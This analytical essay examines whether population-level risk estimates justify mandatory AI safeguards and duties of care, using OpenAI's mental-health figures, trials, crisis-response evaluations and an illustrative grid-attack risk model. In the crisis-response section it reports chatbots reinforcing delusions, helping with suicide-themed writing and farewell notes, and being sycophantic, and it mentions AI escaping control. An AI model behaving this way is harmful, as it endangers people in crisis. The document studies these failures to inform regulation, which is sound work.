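# Population-level risk estimates as grounds for mandatory AI safeguards and duties of care

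## The argument from population risk to legal duty

A population-level risk estimate is an estimate of the amount or chance of harm an activity brings to a whole group, without identifying who will be harmed. Engineers and public health officials have long used them to set rules for factories, dams and medicines. Now that AI systems have hundreds of millions of users, some legislators and campaigners also want to use such estimates to justify requiring AI developers to test their systems, build in protections, or more generally take reasonable care.

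Suppose an AI system has 100 million users, and each has a one-in-ten-million chance per year of suffering some serious harm because of it. Hardly anyone would change their habits over a risk that small, yet we should expect about ten cases a year. If the cases are independent, the chance of a year with no cases is (1 − 1/10,000,000)^100,000,000, or roughly 1 in 22,000, so harm to at least one user is almost certain even though the risk to each is negligible. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week. At the same rate of harm, 700 million users would mean about seventy cases a year.

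### Risk to one person and risk to a population

In Article 3 of the EU's AI Act, risk means the probability of a harm combined with its severity. Individual risk is the chance that one exposed person suffers harm in a given period. Societal risk is the harm expected across everyone exposed, including the chance that many people suffer at once. (Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive or HSE, uses "societal risk" more narrowly in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, for events that kill several people in one go.)

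Population risk can rise while the risk from each product stays the same. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, gives the example of a car with a one-in-100,000 chance per year of killing someone through a technical fault. On average, 1,000 such cars would be expected to cause one death every hundred years, but 10 million would be expected to cause a hundred deaths a year, which the public may well find unacceptable.

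The same chapter breaks individual risk into the probability of an accident and the probability of death if the accident happens. This split also shows where an AI safeguard, a measure that lowers the chance or severity of harm from an AI system, can act. A filter that blocks dangerous replies reduces the first factor, and a referral to a crisis line reduces the second because it helps after something has gone wrong. An evaluation is a structured test of what a system can do or how it behaves, before or after release. It doesn't change the system, but Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, counted awareness as a safeguard because a driver who knows about a hole around the corner is in less danger than one who doesn't. Knowing about the hole reduces the danger only if the driver slows down.

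Kaplan and Garrick also objected to multiplying probability by consequence and calling the product "the risk". A one per cent yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people comes to ten expected deaths a year, as in the opening example. But on average the accident happens in only one year out of a hundred, and nobody dies in the others. A legislator might reasonably treat this case differently from the opening example. The two cases also differ in how people could learn about them.

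### Observed rates and judged probabilities

Debates about AI tend to confuse two kinds of number. An observed rate is the share of current users counted as showing some sign of harm over a given period. OpenAI's published figures on users in apparent mental distress are observed rates. A judged probability is an estimate of the chance of an event that has not happened, such as an epidemic started with an AI system's help. It comes from expert opinion, a risk model, or often both. A risk model is a step-by-step account of how a harm could come about, with a probability or quantity for each step.

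Kaplan and Garrick called the first of these "frequency" and reserved "probability" for a degree of confidence. To give confidence a scale, they imagined a basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. Someone about to draw a coupon blindfolded has a certain confidence that its number will be 632 or lower, and "probability 0.632" means that degree of confidence, whether the subject is a coupon, a horse race or a reactor accident. A probability therefore has a meaning even for an unprecedented event. In their view, a shortage of data is exactly when one has to use probability. The coupon comparison doesn't show whether a given expert's 0.01 deserves belief.

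Past events are a much better test of predictions about frequent harms than of estimates of rare catastrophes. A prediction of ten recognisable cases a year is almost certainly wrong if a year passes with none. But five years without a catastrophe tell us very little about whether an estimate of a one per cent annual risk is right, because there would be a 95 per cent chance of that even if the estimate were correct.

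Observed rates also have a weakness, because a harm can be recognisable without its cause being clear. Suppose a harm already affects ten in every 100,000 people each year with no AI involved. At that base rate, 100 million users would experience 10,000 cases a year. Chance alone would change that total by a hundred or so from year to year, so ten additional cases would be undetectable. Policymakers need to know the attributable share, the part of all cases that would not have occurred without the AI system, and a count of users who came to harm does not reveal it.

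The data behind both kinds of estimate are currently limited. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, found that developers disclose little about how people use their models and that the main databases of AI incidents depend on voluntary reports. Risk models for AI are at an early stage compared with those for nuclear power, and modellers may have to rely on expert judgement where historical data are sparse. The paper also warns that numerical scores can suggest more precision than the evidence supports.

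### Ordinary and statutory duties of care

A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm to others. In English law the idea comes from negligence, a civil wrong for which the injured person can claim compensation. Woods and Perrin (2019), in *Online harm reduction*, list four things a claimant has to establish:

1. The defendant owed the claimant a duty of care to avoid the injury.
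2. The defendant breached that duty by falling short of reasonable care.
3. The breach caused the damage.
4. The damage was not too remote or unforeseeable.

All four elements concern an injury that a particular person has already suffered, so they fit the opening example poorly. If ten people suffer harm because of an AI system and 10,000 others would have suffered the same harm anyway, the numbers alone give each of them about a one-in-a-thousand chance of being among the ten. A civil court asks whether the system more likely than not caused the claimant's injury. Some claimants will have better evidence than the numbers, such as a record of what a chatbot told them. The rest will fail to prove the third element, however careless the developer was.

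Woods and Perrin point to other gaps. Courts have been reluctant to compensate mental injury short of a recognised psychiatric illness, and they seldom hold a defendant liable for what third parties do. Parliament has sometimes legislated to fill such gaps. Under the Occupiers' Liability Act 1957, for example, those who control premises owe their visitors a duty of care, but no regulator enforces it. In the debate over AI and online services, "statutory duty of care" usually means a stronger duty, which legislation sets, a regulator enforces, and a company can breach before anyone is harmed.

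The model for this is British workplace law. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers, "so far as is reasonably practicable", to ensure their employees' safety and to avoid exposing other people to risk through the way they run the business. This means employers must take a precaution unless its cost or difficulty is out of proportion to the risk it removes. Under section 33, breaching either duty is an offence in itself.

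The Court of Appeal explained the consequence in 2011, in two appeals that followed deaths at work, one in a sweet factory and one during litter-picking beside a main road. The In-House Lawyer's *The future is bright, the future is Tangerine* quotes the judge: "Causation of the injury is not an ingredient of either offence." Prosecutors have to prove exposure to a risk, and the court considers what the breach caused at sentencing. They can also prosecute when no accident has happened. The law firm Brabners, in a note on investigations into the chatbot Grok, describes a company convicted over trucks that reversed near pedestrians without barriers between them. There had been no accident, but the company had identified the danger and done too little about it.

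Woods and Perrin proposed applying this scheme to social media. Their regulator would measure harm, press companies to reduce it, then measure again, and could impose large fines if necessary. Individuals could neither sue under the duty nor complain to the regulator, though designated bodies could complain about a company's systems as a whole. They write that the question of whether a breach harmed a particular person "falls away". According to the Online Safety Act Network, which Woods advises, their proposal became the framework for the UK's Online Safety Act 2023. The Australian government announced its own digital duty of care in September 2026, according to the Office of Impact Analysis' *Digital Duty of Care Model for Online Safety* (2026).

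A statutory duty thus removes the obstacle of individual causation, but it does not make every risk unlawful. In the 2011 judgment the court confirmed that the risk must be material, meaning neither trivial nor fanciful. The In-House Lawyer contrasts an earlier case in which a school escaped liability after a pupil jumped from a step and died, because the danger was one of everyday life. A developer could argue that a risk of one in ten million is trivial. The obvious reply is that among 100 million users it amounts to ten deaths a year, which is not trivial. Both court cases concerned a few people at one place, where it made little difference whether risk was judged per person or by total deaths. The difference is large for a system with 100 million users, so whoever drafts a duty for AI has to choose between the two measures.

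### The argument in five premises

The case for imposing legal duties on the strength of a population-level estimate can now be set out in full:

1. Deploying the AI system brings an estimated harm to the population exposed to it.
2. The estimate is sound enough to act on.
3. The harm exceeds what is tolerable, or the developer can cut it at proportionate cost.
4. The developer owes protection to the people exposed, though nobody can name in advance those who will suffer.
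5. Voluntary action and lawsuits after the fact will not provide that protection.

Therefore the law may require evaluations and safeguards, subject to justified departures.

An opponent of premise 1 denies that the system adds to the risk that would exist without it. Bengio and colleagues call this addition "marginal risk", the extent to which releasing a model increases risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. A large number of troubled users or a frightening scenario does not prove premise 1 without a comparison to that existing risk.

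One objection to premise 2 is that the estimate depends too heavily on its makers' assumptions to justify legal compulsion. HSE lists similar complaints about risk assessment in general, including that it reduces a complex issue to a single figure and that officials use it capriciously to legitimise decisions. It answers that an assessment should inform a decision without dictating it, and that controls should err on the side of safety where uncertainty is considerable. Bengio and colleagues say policymakers face an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench useless rules and waiting may allow serious harm. Whether an estimate is "sound enough" surely depends on what it has to support. A rough figure may justify requiring tests even if it could not justify keeping a product off the market.

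Rejecting premise 3 means arguing that people already live with risks of this size and that the burdens of removing this one would outweigh the benefits. Regulators have several tests for whether a risk is tolerable, and these do not all give the same result. The second claim, about burdens, comes up often in the debate over chatbots. In *Why Congress Must Codify a Chatbot Duty of Care*, Nonnecke (2026) reports critics' fears that a duty would stifle innovation and weigh on small firms. She replies that car and toy makers prospered under safety law and that a standard of reasonableness adjusts to a company's means. Her examples show that industries can survive such duties, but not whether the benefits of any particular chatbot safeguard outweigh its burdens.

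Critics of premise 4 deny that a company can owe a duty to a statistical victim, meaning a person whom an activity is expected to harm but whom nobody can identify beforehand, and often not afterwards either. Ordinary negligence law gives these critics some support, since it requires a sufficiently close relationship between the parties. Hurst, in *The Online Harms White Paper*, notes that even an occupier's duty to visitors covers only physical injury and rarely extends to what one visitor does to another. The 1974 Act supports the opposite view, because it already imposes on employers a duty to anyone their business may affect, named or not.

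Premise 5 holds that reputation, companies' own safety policies and the courts will fall short, which its opponents deny. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated frameworks in 2025 for managing the risks of their most capable models, so some companies do act voluntarily. A few jurisdictions had also begun to turn some of these practices into law. Nonnecke, who works for an advocacy group, argues that courts by nature offer remedies only after a child has been harmed.

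*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) identifies four factors that determine whether to rely on lawsuits or regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether those who cause harm could pay for it in full, whether they would be sued at all, and what each system costs to run. With AI, the ten victims hidden among 10,000 will mostly never sue, or will sue and lose, so the prospect of liability gives developers little reason to take care. A catastrophe could also cost more than any developer owns. Both points favour regulation. But developers know their systems far better than any regulator does, which favours letting them choose their own precautions and making them pay for their mistakes. Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984) accounts for both the regulator's ignorance and the weakened threat of lawsuits, and in that model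 it is generally best to use liability and regulation together. Premise 5 is therefore more defensible as a case for adding regulation to lawsuits than for replacing them. Unlike safeguards, mandatory evaluations would also give regulators some of the knowledge they lack.

The conclusion allows a developer to omit a required safeguard or evaluation, or to replace it with something else. In workplace law, section 40 of the 1974 Act covers a similar situation. Once prosecutors have proved that people were exposed to a risk, the employer has to prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable. If legislators applied that rule to AI, a developer could still omit a safeguard, but would have to be able to prove that it had good reasons.

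## Estimating harm from observed use: chatbots and mental health

Mental health is where a developer has come closest to publishing a population-level estimate of harm from its own product. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the share of ChatGPT users whose conversations show signs of a crisis in a given week. OpenAI published the post in October 2025, the same month its chief executive put the number of weekly users at 800 million, according to ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*. Multiplying the share by the number of weekly users gives the third column below.

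| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Number among 800 million | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

Some users show more than one kind of sign, so adding the rows would count them more than once. For suicide, the message figure includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan, which the user figure excludes.

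The numbers come from a system that flags conversations, not from interviews or medical records. The system looks for matches with detailed guides, which OpenAI calls taxonomies, to what distress looks like in a chat and how ChatGPT should respond. OpenAI wrote the guides and reviewed its definitions with outside experts. It describes the results as an initial analysis that "may change materially", and warns that later figures may not be comparable with earlier ones. If the rate fell, a regulator would have to check whether users were better off or OpenAI had changed its definitions.

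By September 2026, more than a billion people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). At the rate in the original estimate, 1.5 million of them would show signs of suicidal planning or intent. Both the users and the models have changed since that estimate, so the current rate may be different.

OpenAI's first report on teenagers followed in October 2026. Teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and fewer than 2 per cent use it for more than three hours at a stretch, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). Earlier that year, OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) reported that nearly nine in ten use it for learning, information, skills or productivity in a given week. These figures measure time and purpose, not distress. A low average can also hide a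 small share of very heavy users, and 2 per cent of a million teenagers is 20,000.

The teen report also covers break reminders. In nearly half of the teen conversations where one appeared, the user took a break or ended the chat within five minutes. OpenAI offered this as evidence that its measures work, but many chats end within five minutes anyway. Measuring how many of the breaks the reminders caused would require a comparison group of teenagers who saw none.

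### Why a flagged user is not a case of harm

Premise 1 is true only if deploying ChatGPT causes harm that would not otherwise have occurred. OpenAI's percentages differ from a count of such harms for several reasons, the most basic of which is that detectors make mistakes.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a detector catches 90 per cent of the users who really are planning or intending suicide, and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else. If the true share is π, the observed share will be

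0.9π + 0.001(1 − π).

Setting this equal to 0.0015 gives π = 0.0005/0.899, or about 0.06 per cent. Of the 1.2 million flagged users, around 400,000 would be genuine cases and 800,000 would be false alarms, while the detector would miss about 44,000 more cases. Small changes in the assumptions change this estimate a great deal. The true share would be 0.11 per cent if the detector wrongly flagged 0.05 per cent of other users, and all the flagged users could be false alarms if it wrongly flagged 0.15 per cent.

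A detector that checks messages one at a time could easily have a false-alarm rate as low as 0.1 per cent of users a week. If it wrongly flags one harmless message in 100,000, someone who sends a hundred such messages a week has about a 0.1 per cent chance of being wrongly flagged that week.

The true share could also be higher than the observed one. If a detector caught only half of the real cases and wrongly flagged 0.01 per cent of other users, the true share would be 0.28 per cent. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes harmful content that got past the company's safeguards, usually because the classifier (the software that sorts content by risk) underestimated its severity. Some people in danger never say anything explicit. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026), in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the non-profit Partnership on AI, list implicit signs such as feeling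 like a burden on others. They add that the best predictor is a past attempt or past self-harm, and that most AI systems have no access to this history.

OpenAI acknowledges the trade-off between false alarms and missed cases, and compares it to testing for a rare disease. But its October 2025 post gives neither error rate, so outsiders can't correct the headline figure for these errors.

The time periods also differ. OpenAI counts people active in a given week, while surveys of mental illness often ask about the past year. If the same 0.15 per cent of users showed signs of suicidal intent every week, the yearly share would also be 0.15 per cent, but if different users did so each week, it would be 52 times as large, or 7.8 per cent. With 800 million users, the yearly total could be anywhere from 1.2 million to about 62 million people. OpenAI could narrow this range by counting distinct accounts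 over a year.

Many of these people would be in the same state if ChatGPT had never existed. EMARKETER's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says* cites a finding that 23.4 per cent of American adults experienced a mental illness in the past year, so any service with hundreds of millions of users will reach a great many people who are unwell. Americans make some 2.2 million suicide attempts a year, or about eight for every thousand adults. If each attempt followed a month of planning, about 0.08 per cent of adults would be planning one in any given week, and people who make plans without acting on them would push the share higher. This estimate is crude, since ChatGPT has users all over the world and not everyone tells a chatbot what they intend. Still, a weekly rate of around 0.1 per cent could occur even if chatbots had no effect on suicide risk.

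Attachment to ChatGPT is different because its base rate without ChatGPT is zero. However, it is uncertain whether the attachment does harm. OpenAI's definition covers signs of exclusive attachment at the expense of real-world relationships, well-being or obligations, but someone who was already isolated may have had few relationships to lose.

People in distress also seek chatbots out. EMARKETER reports that in a survey of 499 American adults who had a continuing mental health condition and had used chatbots, almost half used them for mental health support, mainly because of accessibility and cost. According to Saltz and Leibowicz, up to one in eight American adolescents use chatbots this way. OPB's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that most children say they use chatbots for help with homework and when they feel stressed, lonely or anxious, and that how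 they use them is tied to their mental health. If a chatbot's users are more troubled than other people, the chatbot may have made them worse, or it may be attracting people who can't get a therapist.

Some users get help from chatbots. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, a companion chatbot. Thirty of them, or 3 per cent, mentioned without prompting that it had halted their suicidal thoughts. These are self-reports with no comparison group, so they can't show how many would have recovered anyway. Even so, OpenAI's count doesn't separate users whom the chatbot talked out of suicide from those it encouraged.

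Most people who think about suicide do not die by it. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, co-founder of the first suicide prevention centre, who said that of every hundred people at high risk, only three or four would die by suicide over the next couple of years. Clinicians cannot predict which ones. OpenAI's percentages still give a rough idea of how often someone who may be in danger is talking to ChatGPT, which is a reason to care about what it tells them, whatever the cause of their distress.

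### The attributable share

To get from a count of cases to a count of harms caused, epidemiologists compare people who had an exposure with people who did not. Let p be the share of the population exposed, for instance those who use a chatbot every day. Let RR be the relative risk, meaning the rate of the harm among exposed people divided by the rate among the rest. In a population of N people with an unexposed rate r, there would be Nr cases if nobody were exposed. With exposure there are N(1 − p)r cases among the unexposed and Np × RR × r among the exposed, which comes to Nr(1 + p(RR − 1)). The excess over Nr, divided by this total, is

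attributable share = p(RR − 1) / (1 + p(RR − 1)).

A realistic value of p for American teenagers is about 0.3. Engadget's *Nearly one-third of teens use AI chatbots daily* reports that figure from a Pew Research survey of 1,458 teenagers in autumn 2025. If, again for illustration, daily use raised the risk of some outcome by a fifth (RR = 1.2), the attributable share would be 0.06/1.06, or about 5.7 per cent. Of 10,000 cases a year, about 570 would not have occurred without daily chatbot use.

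If daily use instead lowered the risk by 10 per cent, the formula would give about minus 3 per cent, so taking chatbots away would add cases. The argument for restricting use therefore depends on whether RR is above 1.

The formula also assumes that the exposure causes the difference in risk, which may not be true of a relative risk taken from a survey. Suppose that chatbots have no effect, but that some people are vulnerable for other reasons and have five times the usual risk. If these people are 15 per cent of daily users but only 8 per cent of everyone else, daily users will have a relative risk of (1 + 4 × 0.15)/(1 + 4 × 0.08), or about 1.2. A researcher who put this number into the formula would attribute 570 cases to chatbots when they had caused none. Researchers can adjust for vulnerability if they have measured it well, but many of the people at risk have no diagnosis.

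### Trials, surveys and case reports

Random assignment removes this difficulty because vulnerable people are about equally likely to end up in either group. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent trial with a group that gave up AI. The trial assigned 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to go without AI assistants for either two weeks or a single day, using software that blocked more than thirty assistants. The control group's single day was meant to discourage people from giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, and to keep dropout similar in the two groups.

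Loneliness fell by about 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the control group. Two weeks after the trial, the difference was 0.16, though only 442 participants answered the follow-up survey. People who gave up AI also met more people in person, and their working hours did not change significantly. But Zhao and colleagues found no significant effect on emotional state or broader psychological well-being.

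This causal evidence suggests that ordinary use does a small amount of social harm. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and only 3.2 per cent of the conversations collected were about relationships or personal reflection. Some of those who abstained said they asked friends or colleagues questions they would otherwise have put to an AI. People who had held accounts for longer benefited more from the break, but daily hours of use made no difference, which weakens the case for capping hours. The result doesn't bear directly on suicide or psychosis. Participants also knew which group they were in, and all had agreed in advance to give up AI in exchange for money, so those who depend on it most may not have taken part.

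Other trials have found less or tested something else. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes a trial in which 183 people either talked to an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and the word games were more habit-forming. *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) notes that there is little research on the causal effect of chatbot use on mental health, and that a 2025 trial by Fang and colleagues compared ways of using a chatbot, such as text and voice, but had no group that abstained. It also mentions a three-week comparison of chatbots that were more or less sycophantic (inclined to flatter and agree with the user). Comparisons like these can show that one design is worse than another, which is all a rule about design needs, but they can't show whether chatbots are harmful overall.

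Trials of this size would miss serious harms. Suppose an outcome affects 1 per cent of people a year and chatbot use raises this to 1.2 per cent. A trial would need about 43,000 people in each group, followed for a year, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of significance. If the outcome affects ten people in 100,000, each group would need more than four million people to detect the same proportional increase. Only records on the scale of those held by a national health system or a large developer could cover that many people.

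Most of the literature on severe harms offers other kinds of evidence. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* screened 3,137 articles and kept 119. These include conceptual papers, tests of chatbots on written patient vignettes, studies correlating problematic use with symptoms, and proposals about how a chatbot might reinforce a delusion. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analysed 185 reports of harm from a survey. Its coders found delusions in 102 of them, most often a belief that the AI was conscious. Eleven reports mentioned suicidal thoughts and four mentioned a death by suicide. These reports help to establish what can go wrong but not how often, because nobody knows how many users they were drawn from. The number of similar episodes among people who never used a chatbot is also unknown.

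News coverage has the same gap and is also skewed, because journalists write about the most shocking cases. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* found at least three suicides or attempts to which relatives or clinicians believed a chatbot had contributed, but it notes that descriptions of users' dependency come from media narratives, not validated measures. Even a careful clinical history can leave the chatbot's role uncertain. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a patient whose doctors saw the chatbot as one of several interacting influences, not the primary cause. This case report calls for long-term studies of whole populations to establish how common such harms are.

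Another reason to want longer studies is that a trial lasting two or three weeks could end before problems start. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* reports that clinicians see a minority of users drift into delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks. In the study of 185 reports, the median length of use was 12 months among the 64 people for whom it was recorded.

So premise 1 has reasonable support for a modest effect on loneliness. For suicide and psychosis, the evidence makes a causal contribution plausible in some cases, but it doesn't yield a relative risk reliable enough to use in the formula. It also doesn't show that the overall effect is zero or beneficial. Developers who point to the lack of proof hold much of the data needed to settle the matter.

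### How chatbots respond in a crisis

Researchers can find out far more quickly what a chatbot tells a person in crisis. Transluce, a non-profit that studies AI behaviour, published the most extensive independent evaluation of this kind in August 2026. It covered 77 variants of models released between May 2024 and July 2026 by American and Chinese developers. Software simulated 157 users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, many designed as difficult edge cases. These simulated users held more than 50,000 conversations with the models, or about four for every pairing of a user with a variant.

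Automated judges then scored each conversation for 14 behaviours, which Transluce had defined with more than thirty clinical experts. Half of these behaviours have a well-understood effect on people in crisis, and the rest are more exploratory. To make the simulated users realistic, OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymised information about how people talk to ChatGPT and Claude. *AI safety gaps* (Fried and Mills, 2026) reports that the labs scanned a week of chats and shared patterns, not the conversations themselves.

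Newer models did much better. They almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they reinforced delusions or mania in 2 to 36 per cent of the simulated conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69 to 82 per cent for the older GPT-4o, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. The remaining failures often arose when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task. Newer models still helped with creative writing about suicide when details suggested that the user was writing about themselves, and a few helped with farewell notes. Fried and Mills add that a model may now urge someone to seek support and supply the harmful material in the same reply. A rule that only required a hotline number would not prevent this.

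Transluce tested the older models through the developer interface (API) because they were no longer available in the consumer apps. The apps may have had extra protections, so the improvement for ordinary users could be smaller than the measured improvement. For current models, Transluce compared the apps with the developer interface and found that the apps were not generally safer, apart from showing banners with crisis resources.

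Other tests also show that models have improved, but their results differ on how well models now perform. *K-Bench* (2026) tests models in conversations of up to 20 turns about suicide, self-harm, domestic violence and substance misuse, using simulated patients checked against real conversations between people and AI. It reports that current models can perform "remarkably well" when the risk emerges gradually. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to refer users to help. A model could do well on one of these measures and badly on the other.

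A safeguard can also fail outside the model. On the day of OpenAI's teen report, the campaign group Common Sense Media published a test of more than a dozen accounts on the teenagers' version of ChatGPT. According to Geo News, the system often alerted parents late or not at all after conversations about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, and did not reliably suggest a crisis line. OpenAI replied that linking accounts and activating alerts can take hours, and that much of the testing may have finished before then. Common Sense Media answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough and that none produced a timely alert. A test this small can't establish a failure rate, but a regulator with access to OpenAI's records could settle the dispute quickly.

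OpenAI also built its own open benchmark, MentalHealthBench, with more than 80 licensed experts and released it in September 2026. It covers everyday stress and difficult relationships as well as emergencies. According to DoNews' *OpenAI发布心理健康对话基准MentalHealthBench* (2026), a machine-written news brief, it contains 1,215 synthetic conversations in 19 languages and 5,262 weighted scoring criteria. The wider range is useful because a model trained only to avoid disasters may become evasive with users who aren't in crisis. Saltz and Leibowicz warn that a chatbot that cuts off a conversation may abandon someone in crisis, which can itself be harmful.

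Readers can easily mistake scores on such tests for failure rates in ordinary use. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that its new GPT-5 model complied with the company's own standards in 91 per cent of more than 1,000 challenging conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77 per cent for the previous version. ABC7 News reported this as an admission that ChatGPT fails to direct people to help 9 per cent of the time. But OpenAI had chosen the conversations because they were likely to go wrong, and its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* states that error rates on its new mental health tests "are not representative of average production traffic". Multiplying 1.2 million people by 9 per cent, which gives 108,000, would therefore not be a valid estimate of weekly failures.

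A sound estimate of the harm from bad replies would multiply three quantities: how many people talk to the chatbot while in a crisis, how often it answers them badly, and how much a bad answer raises their chance of coming to harm. OpenAI's detection figures are a rough estimate of the first. Tests on hard cases rank models but don't give the rate of bad answers in real use, which a developer could estimate by having clinicians read a random sample of flagged conversations. Clinicians would not settle every case, since those who rated responses for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time. OpenAI estimates that its October 2025 update cut undesirable responses in real use by 65 to 80 per cent, but this doesn't show how many remain. How much a bad answer raises the chance of harm is almost unknown.

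### Duties that this evidence supports

Premise 2 requires an estimate that is sound enough for the duty in question. Duties to measure and report require very little evidence, only that large numbers of people talk to chatbots while in danger and that no one outside the companies can check the figures. A useful reporting rule would require developers to publish their detector's error rates along with any percentage, count distinct users over a year as well as a week, and run old and new definitions side by side whenever they changed them. It would also require them to give independent researchers a way to study outcomes while protecting users' privacy. OpenAI published its figures voluntarily and chose what to include, so a competitor with worse figures could publish none.

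The evidence also supports a duty to respond well in a crisis, even without proof that chatbots make people suicidal. The duty depends on people in crisis using chatbots, on some replies being clearly worse than others, and on better replies being feasible. Transluce's comparison of old and new models is good evidence for the last two. Nobody has measured how many lives better replies save, but that is a weak objection to a rule that a chatbot must not help plan a suicide or confirm a delusion.

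How far the duty should go depends on how much harm false alarms do. In the illustrative example, two of every three flagged users were not in danger. Showing a crisis line to 800,000 people who don't need it does little harm. Alerting their parents or calling the police could do more, since Saltz and Leibowicz report that emergency intervention can be dangerous for some minorities and that fear of involuntary detention keeps some people from calling helplines. A legislator who wants intrusive safeguards should therefore demand a more accurate detector first.

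Age-based bans, mandatory time limits and product withdrawal orders need causal evidence because they restrict access for people who may benefit from chatbots as well as those who may be harmed. If RR is below 1 for some group, applying such a rule to that group would increase the harm it was meant to prevent. Awarding damages to an individual requires a different kind of causal evidence, about what a chatbot did to that person. The trial by Zhao and colleagues begins to provide the first kind, but a small rise in loneliness among productivity users is a weak reason for a ban.

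Legislators could require developers to produce stronger evidence rather than wait for it. OpenAI could show break reminders to a random half of eligible teenagers and compare how the two groups fare, which would answer the question its teen report leaves open. It could also introduce new safeguards in some regions before others, so that researchers could compare hospital admissions over the same months. Such experiments would be unethical for a protection already known to save lives, but the case for running one on break reminders is strong because their benefit is unknown.

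## Estimating the risk of catastrophes that have not happened

Researchers can count cases of harm from chatbots, but there are no known cases of someone starting an epidemic with an AI system's help, or of an AI system escaping human control and killing large numbers of people. To estimate these risks, researchers either build a risk model or ask experts for the overall probability. Both methods depend on judgement, but a risk model has a separate number for each stage, so critics can see which judgement to dispute.

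### Building a risk model

One of the first systematic attempts to do this for AI misuse comes from the research organisation SaferAI and its partners. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, follow six steps:

1. Choose a scenario, with a type of attacker, a target and a method.
2. Split it into the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance of getting through each stage, and the damage if the attack succeeds.
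3. Estimate all of these without AI, using incident records and expert review.
4. Pick a measurable sign of AI ability, such as the score on a test of hacking tasks.
5. Ask experts how an AI system with a given score would change each estimate.
6. Multiply everything together, carrying the uncertainty through.

In an invented example, criminal groups try to black out a region by attacking its electricity network. The probability for each stage of the attack is conditional on the attackers having completed the earlier stages.

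| Quantity | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 20 | 30 |
| Chance of getting into the network | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Chance of then reaching the control systems | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Chance of then causing a blackout | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| Chance that it lasts long enough to kill people | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Deadly attacks a year | 0.002 | 0.018 |
| Deaths per deadly attack | 500 | 500 |
| Expected deaths a year | 1 | 9 |

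Without AI, there would be a deadly attack about every 500 years, and with AI, about every 56 years. AI doubles the attackers' chance of success at two stages, raises it by 50% at another stage, and increases the number of attempts by 50%. Because these increases multiply, the risk is nine times as high. Premise 1 concerns the difference between the columns, which is eight expected deaths a year.

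Suppose the modeller has overestimated the last probability tenfold, and it is really 0.005 in both columns. Then AI adds 0.8 deaths a year. If the modeller has underestimated it tenfold, AI adds 80. A bad guess at this one probability can make the estimate wrong by a factor of ten, even if the other numbers are accurate. In either case, the risk with AI is still nine times the risk without it, because the error affects both columns equally. This kind of error therefore matters much more for judging whether the risk is too high to accept than for judging whether AI makes things worse.

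An error in estimating AI's own effect also changes the ratio. If AI led to 300 attempts a year instead of 30, the expected deaths would be 90. The number of people who might try has no fixed upper limit, unlike a probability, which can't exceed one.

Modellers express uncertainty about each input as a range. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer picks a random value from each range, multiplies the values together, and repeats this thousands of times to show how widely the results spread. Suppose the number of attempts and the four probabilities in the right-hand column could each be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. If the errors were independent, some would cancel out, and the result would usually lie between about 2 and 42 deaths a year. If all five were wrong in the same direction by the same factor, the range would be 0.3 to 288 deaths a year.

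The wider range may better reflect the uncertainty. Drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that most current risk models treat the quantities they combine as independent, which is rarely justified. An AI system that is unexpectedly good at writing malicious software will probably also be unexpectedly good at avoiding detection. Modelling these links is laborious because the number of pairs grows quickly, from 10 with five quantities to 45 with ten. Workshop participants also doubted that finer detail is worthwhile when the data are poor, because it can give a false sense of accuracy.

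### Where the numbers come from

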